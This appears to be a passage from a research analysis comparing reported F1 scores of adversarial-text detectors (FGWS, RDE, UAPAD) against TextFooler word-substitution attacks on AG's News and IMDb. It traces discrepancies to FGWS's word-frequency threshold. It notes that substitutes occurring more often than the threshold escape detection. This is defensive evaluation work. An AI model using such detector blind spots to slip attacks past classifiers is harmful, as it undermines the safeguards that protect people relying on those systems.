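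The frequency threshold δ is another possible cause. Mozes and colleagues tuned it only for IMDb and SST-2, so anyone using FGWS on AG's News has to choose a new value, and Gao and colleagues don't report theirs. With a low threshold, FGWS could miss many substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's median substitute on AG's News occurs 18 times in the training set, so if FGWS marked only words with fewer than 10 occurrences, it would miss more than half of the substitutes.

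RDE provides a rough check because it doesn't use word frequencies. On AG's News, Gao and colleagues measured an F1 for RDE that was only 7 to 8 points lower than Yoo, Jang and colleagues did, but their F1 for FGWS was 20 to 26 points lower. This suggests a problem specific to FGWS, such as its threshold or word list. On IMDb, both detectors scored 14 to 18 points lower, which suggests a difference in the texts or the classifier. However, the published RDE scores on IMDb have the same inconsistency as UAPAD's.

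The cause is therefore uncertain, but it matters for judging UAPAD's apparent lead. On news items attacked with TextFooler, UAPAD's F1 is 36 points higher than FGWS's in the study that introduced UAPAD, but only about 9 points higher than FGWS's scores elsewhere.
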